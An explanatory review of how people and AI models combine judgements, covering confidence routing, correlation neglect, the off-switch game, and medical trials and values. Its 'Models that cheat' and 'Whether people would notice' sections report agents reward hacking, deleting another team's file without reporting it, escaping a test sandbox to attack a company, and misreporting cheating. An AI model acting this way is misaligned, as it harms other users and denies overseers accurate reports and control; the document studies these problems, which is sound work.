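Help from the model made people more accurate where the model was already right and much less accurate where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy changed little. The opportunity for people to complement the model therefore shrank by around 40%. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the different kinds of help, so differences between the groups may explain part of this fall. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the fall was large and occurred with two kinds of help from two models.

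In one question, people had to judge which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. All three people who answered without help chose that reply, as the user had. All three who saw the model's explanation, which described the film question as out of place, chose the other reply. The objection sounded reasonable, but people could not check it because neither they nor the model could see the earlier conversation, which might have explained the film.

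Splitting a question into smaller ones can also miss what the original question was meant to find out. Xu and colleagues tried this on 17 questions about deception, and all 17 final answers were wrong. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced smaller questions about gardening advice, but none about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The method did help with questions that divide naturally, such as those that require finding several facts in a long text.

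### Why routing fails

Routing usually relies on confidence. It needs more than good calibration to work, though people often assume that calibration is enough. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. But a model that was right on 69% of questions and stated 69% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated and still useless for routing, because nobody could use its confidence to choose which answers to replace.

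Routing needs confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. This can be tested with AUC, the measure used in the transplant study, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50%. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 73% and Gemini's 68%, while the level of agreement among the three people scored 64%. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini's confidence scored about 50% on the deception questions, so it was no use for routing them.

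Rescaling confidence scores can fix calibration but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A standard method reduced the average gap between GPT-5-mini's confidence and its accuracy from about 18 percentage points to 5. It replaces each score with a better calibrated one, for example turning every 95% into 80%. The answers stay in the same order, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does. Rescaling is still useful for putting a person's confidence and a model's on the same scale.

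The hardest cases for a router are those the model consistently gets wrong. One of Shi and colleagues' confidence measures is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question five times. On unsafe instructions for the household robot, Sonnet was wrong all five times in 39 cases that people got right. The router kept Sonnet's answer in these cases because all five answers agreed.

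Another approach ignores confidence and assigns each question according to its type. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people did well on facts they could find with one search and at recognising manipulation, while the model was better at chains of reasoning and at technical sabotage. Shi and colleagues wrote these patterns into instructions for another OpenAI model, which decided from the question alone whether a person or the AI system should answer it. Averaged over the eight tests, this method did about a point worse than always using the AI system's answer, a difference small enough to be chance. Patterns from one set of tasks did not carry over to another, even though several researchers had worked on both.

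### The "no free lunch" theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved in 2025 that confidence can mislead a router even when both judges are perfectly calibrated. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe it as a negative result about combining calibrated predictions without data on how the judges' predictions are related. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and has these conditions:

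1. Each judge gives a calibrated probability.
2. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a single answer, with no element of chance.
3. The aim is to get as many answers right as possible.
4. Nothing is known about how the two judges' predictions are related.

Any such rule will do worse than the less accurate judge in some situations unless it essentially always follows the same judge. The exception is that a rule can safely follow a calibrated judge who says 0% or 100%, because that judge is never wrong in those cases.

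An invented example shows why. Two judges each answer 1,000 questions, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%. They disagree on 100 questions, and on each of those one judge is 90% confident and the other 60%. The table shows how many questions each method gets right in two situations.

| | Questions | Situation A | Situation B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both 90% sure, and they agree | 450 | 450 right | 400 right |
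| Both 60% sure, and they agree | 450 | 250 right | 300 right |
| They disagree | 100 | The less confident judge is always right | The more confident judge is always right |
| Either judge alone | 1,000 | 750 right | 750 right |
| Following the more confident judge | 1,000 | 700 right | 800 right |
| Following the less confident judge | 1,000 | 800 right | 700 right |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated in both situations. For example, in situation A a judge who is 90% sure is right on 450 of 500 questions, because all 50 mistakes are on questions where the judges disagree. The confidence scores and the judges' accuracy are the same in A and B, but the rule that works in one fails in the other. Situation A could arise if the judges share reliable evidence on most questions and a misleading clue occasionally makes one of them overconfident.

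Complementarity is still possible under the theorem, but someone has to find out how the judges' answers are related, usually from past cases with known outcomes. The neuroscience study in the previous section did this by fitting its weights to other questions. A hospital that starts using a new model doesn't have such cases for that model.

Learning to defer means training a system to predict, for each case, whether to use the person's answer or the model's. Developers train it on cases for which they have both answers and the correct one. The system can learn, for instance, that a particular doctor is better than the model at reading children's X-rays, regardless of either one's stated confidence.

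Shi and colleagues tried a version of this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose internal state they could read. They trained a router on 794 questions to predict from that state whether people or the model would do better. On more than 3,100 new questions, the router sent 95.8% to people and got only 13 more right than people alone. It had mostly learned that people were better than this model, rather than which questions the model would do better on.

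More data might help, but standard methods also assume that a person's ability stays fixed. It may change with experience and with any help the model gives. A router trained on people's unaided answers could therefore misestimate their ability once they start to see the model's suggestions.

### Why people weigh advice badly

In most real arrangements, the person, rather than a router, chooses between the answers. They can over-rely on the model by accepting its answer when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its answer when it is right. In the experiments by Berger and colleagues described in the previous section, people mostly under-relied, switching to a correct AI answer only about a third of the time. Shi and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly over-relied. On one deception test, when the model's top suggestion was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from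 the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

These results are compatible. In Berger and colleagues' experiments, people answered before they saw the advice. Shi and colleagues showed the suggestions first, so people had no answer of their own to defend. Whether people answer before or after seeing advice may therefore matter as much as their general attitude to AI, although the tasks also differed.

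Telling people to trust AI more, or less, would not fix either problem, because it would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. People need a way to tell good advice from bad, and the usual attempts to provide one have had mixed results. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected team performance. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI systems that gave explanations, but it reports this only for augmentation.

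### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also make the mistake of treating a model's advice as independent when it rests on evidence they have already used, which is called correlation neglect. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Amin and colleagues calculate that the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease after one flag, and an 83.1% chance after two independent flags. But if both flags are based on the same shadow on the same scan, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks this may start treating a patient who is probably healthy.

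Amin and colleagues build a general model of this mistake. A person tries to estimate a quantity, such as how far a disease has progressed, from three sources: what is known about patients in general, the person's own evidence, and the AI system's estimate. Each source has a precision, written $\tau$, which is one divided by the variance of its error. If the sources were independent, the best estimate would be an average weighted by precision:

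$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\tau_0\mu_0 + \tau_H H + \tau_A A}{T}, \qquad T = \tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the average for patients in general, $H$ is the person's own estimate and $A$ is the AI system's. The person uses this formula whether or not the sources are independent. Let $\lambda$ be the overlap, meaning the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has. The average squared error is then

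$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

The first term is what the error would be with no overlap, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ are both 1, $\tau_A$ is 0.5 and the overlap is 80%. A person who ignores the AI system has an average squared error of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H) = 0.500$. If the person uses the advice without allowing for the overlap, $T$ is 2.5 and the error is $0.400 + 0.128 = 0.528$, so accurate information makes the person less accurate. Someone who allowed for the overlap would have an error of 0.493, which is only slightly better than ignoring the AI system, because just a fifth of its evidence is new.

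The effect of advice depends on the overlap and how good the AI system is. The table keeps $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ at 1, so an AI system with a precision of 1 is exactly as good as the person.

| Overlap | AI precision at which the team is best | AI precision above which the AI system alone is best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Up to 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 50% | Up to 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 67% | 0.67 to 1.11 | 1.11 |
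| 80% | Never | 1.00 |

At 67% overlap, advice from a weak AI system makes the person's decisions worse. With a slightly better system, the person and the AI together do better than either alone, but a system only 11% more precise than the person does better by itself than the team does. At 80% overlap, the team is never the best choice. If people correctly allowed for the overlap, advice would never make their decisions worse, whatever its precision, so these limits come entirely from how people use the advice.

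The overlap will often be high when a person and a language model read the same written file, and should be lower when the person has private information, such as how a patient looks. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap in practice. The model of joint decisions also assumes that people give advice the full weight its accuracy would deserve if it were independent, but Berger and colleagues' results suggest that they often give it less.

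In 2023, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists assess X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments on average, but the AI predictions did not. Amin and colleagues note that the predictions made diagnosis worse in some cases. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and didn't account for the fact that both relied partly on the same evidence.

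These mistakes partly cancel out, since advice that repeats what a doctor already knows deserves less weight. But a radiologist who discounts every prediction by the same amount will still give too much weight to one that repeats their own reading, and too little to one that reflects something they missed. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI system alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

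### Showing evidence without a verdict

Fact-checking is one task on which people and an AI system together have been more accurate than the better of the two alone. Xu and colleagues report that in a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues, the AI system was right 87.7% of the time and people 80.6%. Choosing between their answers based on the AI system's confidence raised accuracy to 89.3%, which removed about one in eight of the AI system's errors. The conditions were favourable, since people were only seven points less accurate than the AI system, compared with 19 points in Xu and colleagues' own experiment.

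Jain and colleagues also gave people several kinds of help. People relied too much on the AI system when they saw its verdict, along with its explanation and confidence. Showing them only the search results and the evidence it had found led them to rely on the system more appropriately. With the evidence alone, people still have to reach their own verdict, so they are more likely to notice when the evidence doesn't support the AI system's verdict.

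Suggested answers instead made people less accurate on a similar task in Shi and colleagues' experiment. People answering factual questions without help were right 80.4% of the time on the questions kept back for testing. When they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, which in this role could not search the web, their accuracy fell to 53.3%. Shi and colleagues propose testing the effect of giving people evidence without a verdict, and of having them answer before they see any advice. They recommend trying both on questions the model gets wrong with high confidence, because a router that relies on the model's confidence would never send those questions to a person.

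## Decisions in which the model's goals and the person's differ

The experiments described so far scored each answer against one that the researchers took to be correct. Many decisions have no correct answer until someone has said what the decision should achieve. Take a patient whose lungs are failing and who can have either a breathing tube or care aimed only at comfort. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tube gives a 25% chance of full recovery, a 45% chance of surviving but needing a breathing machine for life, and a 30% chance of dying anyway. A patient who refuses it will die within days. If death counts as 0, full recovery as 1 and life on the machine as $v$, the expected value of the tube is

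$$0.25 + 0.45v$$

One patient would still enjoy books and visits from family, and sets $v$ at 0.4. The tube is then worth 0.43, so this patient should accept it. Another thinks life on the machine would be much worse than death, and sets $v$ at −0.8. The tube is then worth −0.11, so this patient should refuse. Both understand the same forecast and choose correctly. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients thought that needing a breathing tube to live would be as bad as death or worse. A model that recommended what most patients want would still be wrong for the others.

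A person can contribute a goal as well as an accurate answer. This matters in three situations. If developers have trained a model towards something other than what its user wants, someone has to notice and stop it. If the people affected want different things, each needs a way to be heard. If nobody has settled what they want yet, someone has to decide.

### How much a person's judgement is worth

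In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, the three percentages are prediction and $v$ is judgement. A better model would improve the percentages but not change $v$. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, so better forecasts generally make working out the payoffs more worthwhile.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb qualify this in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which shows that better prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgement and lowers the value of others. The bank from the first section illustrates the second effect. With a 5% chance of fraud, the right decision depends on whether refusing an honest customer costs more or less than about $26. A better model might sort the same payments into some with a 0.1% chance of fraud and others with a 60% chance. The bank should then approve the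 first kind if lost goodwill costs more than 50 cents, and refuse the second kind unless it costs more than $750, so it hardly ever needs to estimate the goodwill. In medicine, better prediction can make judgement more valuable. If a new test identifies the few patients likely to suffer a serious side effect, those patients face a choice that nobody would previously have known to offer them.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions. That can be reasonable if the input takes more effort than the improvement is worth.

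### Models that cheat

Developers can reward a model only for results they can measure, so it may learn to produce the measured result in a way nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more results.

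| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

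In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A test that checked only for free space would have counted this as a success.

Given the margin of error, Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. The scenarios presumably contain a shortcut, in which case the rates would overstate how often agents cheat in everyday use. Still, the rates for Google's models range from 8% to 63%, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train each model.

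Cheating can also affect systems outside the task. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### The off-switch game

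Asking a person before acting can prevent harm, but it also gives the person a chance to block something useful. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, work out when asking is worthwhile. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$, but it doesn't know $U$. It has three options:

1. Act at once, which is worth $U$.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
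3. Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth $U$, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person. Its gain from asking, compared with the better of the other two options, is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$.

Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If the robot acts alone, the expected value is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$. If it asks a person who always sees the true value, the person stops the harmful action and the expected value is $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Now suppose that the person makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, whether the action is good or harmful. The expected value is then

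$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 \;-\; 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 20 = 6.8$$

which is slightly worse than not asking. This person stops four out of five harmful actions, but harmful actions are rare. In 100 cases, the person prevents eight harmful actions and blocks 18 good ones. Asking pays only if the error rate is below two in eleven, or about 18%.

The answer also depends on how unsure the robot is. The table changes the probability of harm and keeps everything else the same.

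| Chance that the action is harmful | Acting alone | Asking someone who never errs | Asking someone who errs a fifth of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 |

Even a person who errs a fifth of the time is worth asking once the chance of harm is above one in nine. A model has more reason to ask when it is uncertain about the goal, and less when the person's judgement is poor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery. The goal is clear and the toddler's judgement is bad, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

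People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic person. If someone wrongly blocks the +10 action a fifth of the time, the formula implies that they will wrongly allow the −20 action only one time in 17. Asking is then worth 7.08, just enough to beat acting alone.

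*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game, proving that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever mistakes the person makes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that if the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Developers may therefore have a reason to make a model very uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an underconfident robot is ineffective, while an overconfident one is hard to correct. They also assume that the robot can learn about the person's goals only by proposing the action. With another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

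A bigger problem is the assumption that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the person. A model that has learned to maximise a test score doesn't have that reason to leave its off switch alone. The calculation can still help a hospital or firm decide which of a model's actions need approval, but the hospital or firm has to enforce that requirement itself.

### Whether people would notice

A person can't stop a harmful action without recognising it, and in the experiments on joint decisions, people given a model's suggestions were poor at spotting deceptive behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates between 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1%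 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem, because when AISI did so, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention it in their written reasoning either.

AISI does not assume the models meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules. But it makes little difference to someone checking the work whether a false report is a lie or a mistake. AISI found the cheating by having another language model read the full record of each run, and it reviews the runs behind its published results by hand. A person who reads only the final answer would probably miss much of the cheating.

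A person who misses a lot of cheating can still be useful. In the off-switch example, someone who allows every good action and stops only one harmful action in five raises the expected value from 7 to 7.4. The person who wrongly blocks a fifth of good actions and allows a fifth of harmful ones stops four times as many harmful actions, but lowers the expected value to 6.8. When harm is rare, false alarms can reduce the expected value more than missed cases do, so people benefit from evidence that is hard to misread, such as a list of the files an agent deleted. Even then, an improvement of 0.4 may be too small to justify the person's time.

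### When the person's goals are the problem

Employees can also want something different from their employer. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) mentions a lorry driver who takes a detour to have lunch in a friend's town, and a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender. In the paper's basic model, the AI system has the organisation's goals but is unreliable, while the employee has somewhat different goals and must make an effort to be well informed.

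The organisation has to choose a project. Its favourite is worth $B$ to it, and the employee's favourite is worth only $\alpha B$. The AI system identifies the organisation's favourite with probability $E$. The employee finds out what the projects are worth with probability $e$, which rises with effort. Whoever has authority picks their own favourite if they know it, and otherwise accepts the other's suggestion. The organisation's expected gain is

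$$e\alpha B + (1-e)EB \quad \text{if the employee has authority}$$

$$EB + (1-E)e\alpha B \quad \text{if the AI system has authority}$$

If the employee's effort $e$ stays the same, the organisation can't lose by giving authority to the AI system. But the employee will make less effort if the AI system usually decides, which Athey and colleagues describe as the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

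Suppose $B$ is 100 and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The employee gains 1 from their own favourite and 0.5 from the organisation's, and loses $e^2/2$ by exerting effort $e$. The employee's best choice of $e$ is then $1-E/2$ with authority and $1-E$ without it.

| AI reliability $E$ | Employee's $e$ with authority | Organisation's gain | Employee's $e$ without authority | Organisation's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
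| No AI system | 100% | 80.0 | – | – |
| 50% | 75% | 72.5 | 50% | 70.0 |
| 70% | 65% | 76.5 | 30% | 77.2 |
| 90% | 55% | 84.5 | 10% | 90.8 |

If the AI system is 50% reliable, the employee should have authority, even though the AI system shares the organisation's goals and the employee doesn't. If it is 70% reliable, the AI system should have authority. In both cases the organisation would do better without the AI system, because it loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the AI system's contribution. With these numbers, the AI system is worth having only if it is more than 75% reliable.

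An organisation may therefore prefer a less reliable AI system than it could have. Athey and colleagues find conditions in which it would choose a biased one, which they call "antagonistic AI", because an employee who dislikes the system's recommendations will work harder to avoid needing them. These results are theoretical, and how far real employees' effort falls has to be measured. The results also depend on the AI system having the organisation's goals, and Gray Swan's results give some reason to doubt that it would.

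An important objection to relying on professionals to protect their clients' interests is that professionals have interests and habits of their own. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in American health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. Requiring a doctor's approval therefore doesn't guarantee a decision that reflects what the patient wants.

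### Whose values medical advice reflects

When two patients need the same donor kidney, an accurate forecast of how long each would live with it doesn't settle who should get it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how models handle uncertain facts more than how they handle ethical trade-offs like this one.

Chandak and colleagues studied such trade-offs by giving 12 models and 25 doctors in the United States 50 written cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one case, the choice was whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. The researchers marked whether each option promoted (+1), violated (−1) or did not affect (0) four values: autonomy, which means respecting the patient's wishes; beneficence, acting in the patient's interest; nonmaleficence, avoiding harm; and justice. They then looked for the weights $w_v$ that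 best explained each decision-maker's choices:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_v$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, and $\Delta_v$ is the first option's mark for value $v$ minus the second's. Suppose the first option respects the patient's wishes but risks harm, and the second overrides those wishes but avoids the harm. Then $\Delta$ is 2 for autonomy and −2 for nonmaleficence. With weights of 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for nonmaleficence, the right-hand side is 0.6, which means a 65% chance of choosing the first option. The researchers then rescaled each decision-maker's weights to add up to 100%.

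The doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Individual models were much more consistent. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors.

Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range found among individual doctors. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the doctors as a group. These weights are uncertain, because only six of the 12 models kept the same top value when other doctors marked the cases again. The models that differed most from the doctors were mostly the same, however. Newer versions may also have different priorities.

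Patients who see different doctors get advice with somewhat different priorities, but if a hospital uses one model, every patient gets advice with the same priorities. Chandak and colleagues found that models differed from one another about as much as doctors did, so consulting several models might help, though the benefit could be small. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 short ethical dilemmas, and pairs of models agreed 79% of the time on average. Four of the models endorsed the proposed action in 39% to 44% of their answers, while Llama-3-8B, a small and old model, did so in only 17%.

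### Learning what a patient wants

A model doesn't need the right priorities built in if it can find out the patient's. It could ask the patient facing the breathing tube how they would feel about life on a machine, explain what that life involves, and base its recommendation on the answer. The patient would supply the judgement and the model the prediction, so neither would require a doctor. This works only if the model's advice changes with the patient's answer. Chandak and colleagues note that earlier research found it hard to change models' values on request. In their own tests of three models, rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9% of decisions, while reversing their meaning changed 23%. Some of the other decisions may have depended on medical facts that stayed the same, so it is hard to say how many should have changed.

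When a patient is unconscious, a relative usually has to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard known as substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found relatives got this wrong in roughly a third of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that relatives do no better than chance, which seems too strong, since guessing between two options would be wrong half the time.

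In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting the patient's choice statistically. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations, then use facts such as age, religion and education to estimate what a particular patient would choose. A newer proposal, the personalised patient preference predictor, would further train a language model on the patient's own messages and other digital records.

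Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised version is unnecessary if the records show what the patient would want, because people can read them directly, with more of the context. If the records don't show this, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. The first point is weaker, because the relevant remark could be one message among 50,000 and the family may have an hour to decide. But a model could find that message and show it to the family without imitating the patient.

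*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* acknowledges that research has not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than relatives do. It also reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people never state their wishes in advance, and that the documents of those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises.

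### Goals that nobody has settled

Some patients have never thought about living on a breathing machine, so they have no preference to predict. Institutions can lack preferences too. A hospital with a limited budget for rare diseases may never have decided whether to share it equally among patients or spend most of it on the sickest.

If the hospital asks a model, the wording of the request may determine the answer. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that every model it tested prioritised justice in decisions about rare diseases, mainly by favouring equal shares, possibly at the expense of patients with greater medical need. The stated decision-maker affected the models' priorities more than the facts about the patient did. The models favoured justice when the decision-maker was a committee, and moved towards autonomy and beneficence when it was a single doctor or a team. An administrator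 who tells the model that it is advising a committee could therefore unintentionally change how the hospital shares out its budget.

Models can still help people to decide. In Chandak and colleagues' study, the models' explanations mentioned on average 86% of the values at stake, with both sides of each case counting equally. A committee could use such an explanation to check for considerations it had overlooked, and then choose for itself. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* argues that the legitimacy of a clinical judgement depends partly on who makes it and whether they accept responsibility for the outcome. That is a reason for people to set the goal even if a model's predictions are perfect, but a weaker reason for a doctor to approve every decision, because the committee could choose a policy once and have a model apply it to thousands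 of patients.

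## Trials of doctors, models and doctors using models

Medicine has the most direct tests of complementarity. In several randomised trials, doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model, and the model also answered the same cases alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested diagnosis with OpenAI's GPT-4. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) used the same model to test management, meaning decisions about tests, treatment and follow-up. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), doctors diagnosed very hard cases with or without AMIE, a Google model specialised for diagnosis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues,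 2026), GPT-4 compared its own answer with the doctor's.

| Trial | What the score measures | Doctors | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (2024) | Marks for diagnostic reasoning, median | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management with GPT-4 (2025) | Marks for management decisions, average | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Hard cases with AMIE (2025) | Correct diagnosis in the first ten listed | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
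| Diagnosis, GPT-4 answering first (2026) | Marks for diagnostic reasoning, average | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Diagnosis, doctor answering first (2026) | Marks for diagnostic reasoning, average | 75% | 82% | 87% |

Doctors without a model could still use search engines and medical reference works. The scores measure different things, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Doctors did better with the model than without it in every row, though the difference in the first row could easily be chance. They did not do better than the model alone in any row. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far stronger, so the table shows how doctors used early models.

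### Diagnosis with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training, an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 marked every part of the answer, so a score of 74% is the share of marks earned, not the share of patients diagnosed correctly.

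Access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 2 points, with a margin of error from −4 to 8, after allowing for differences between doctors and between cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. The margin of error for that comparison is wide, from 2 to 30 points, because GPT-4 was run only three times through six cases.

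Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors gained so little because they did not know how to prompt the model. The researchers had refined their prompts to GPT-4 over several attempts but gave the doctors no training in prompting. The doctors may also have kept to their first idea when GPT-4 contradicted it, as people did in Berger and colleagues' experiments. Or they may have misjudged how much weight its advice deserved, as radiologists did with AI predictions. The trial did not test any of these explanations.

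### Management with GPT-4

Management decisions often have no single right answer. Goh and colleagues' management trial gives the example of a two-centimetre lump that doctors find by chance in the upper part of a patient's lung. The lump is probably cancer, but what to do next depends on the patient. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back, a scan for someone who dislikes invasive procedures, and repeated imaging for someone who has little time left.

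In this trial, 92 doctors worked on five cases and received the information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points more after statistical adjustment, and took about two minutes longer per case. Longer answers tended to earn more marks, and allowing for length reduced the advantage to 3.7 points. Graders also didn't deduct marks for wrong answers, so a doctor could gain by adding every suggestion GPT-4 made. In a separate check for harm, however, about the same share of answers could have caused severe harm in both groups, 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

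Doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, but the margin of error runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss from working together. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, suggests that the two GPT-4 trials may have had different results because of differences in tasks, scoring or how the doctors received information.

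Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same five cases to a newer model, o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Its median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 41% for doctors using GPT-4. Longer answers are unlikely to explain the difference. In the management trial, scores were about 0.3 points higher for each extra 100 characters. At that rate, an answer would need about 14,000 more characters to gain the 42 points that separated o1-preview from doctors using GPT-4. Doctors using o1-preview might also have scored far more than 41%, but Brodeur and colleagues tested the model only on its own.

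### Hard cases with AMIE

McDuff and colleagues used 302 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as puzzles for experts. Twenty doctors listed possible diagnoses, first unaided and then with help. For each case, one doctor could use search engines and other standard sources, while another could also question AMIE. The doctors saw the images and tables in the case reports, but AMIE received only the main text.

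AMIE helped doctors to list the correct diagnosis more than it helped them to rank it first. Doctors ranked it first in 24.3% of cases with search and 25.2% with AMIE, while AMIE alone did so in 29.2%. A longer list is useful if it leads the doctor to order the right test, but it can also lead to tests the patient doesn't need. In 11 cases, doctors dropped the correct diagnosis from their list after using AMIE. The same thing happened in 12 cases with search, so AMIE doesn't seem to have been unusually misleading.

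### Making doctor and model compare answers

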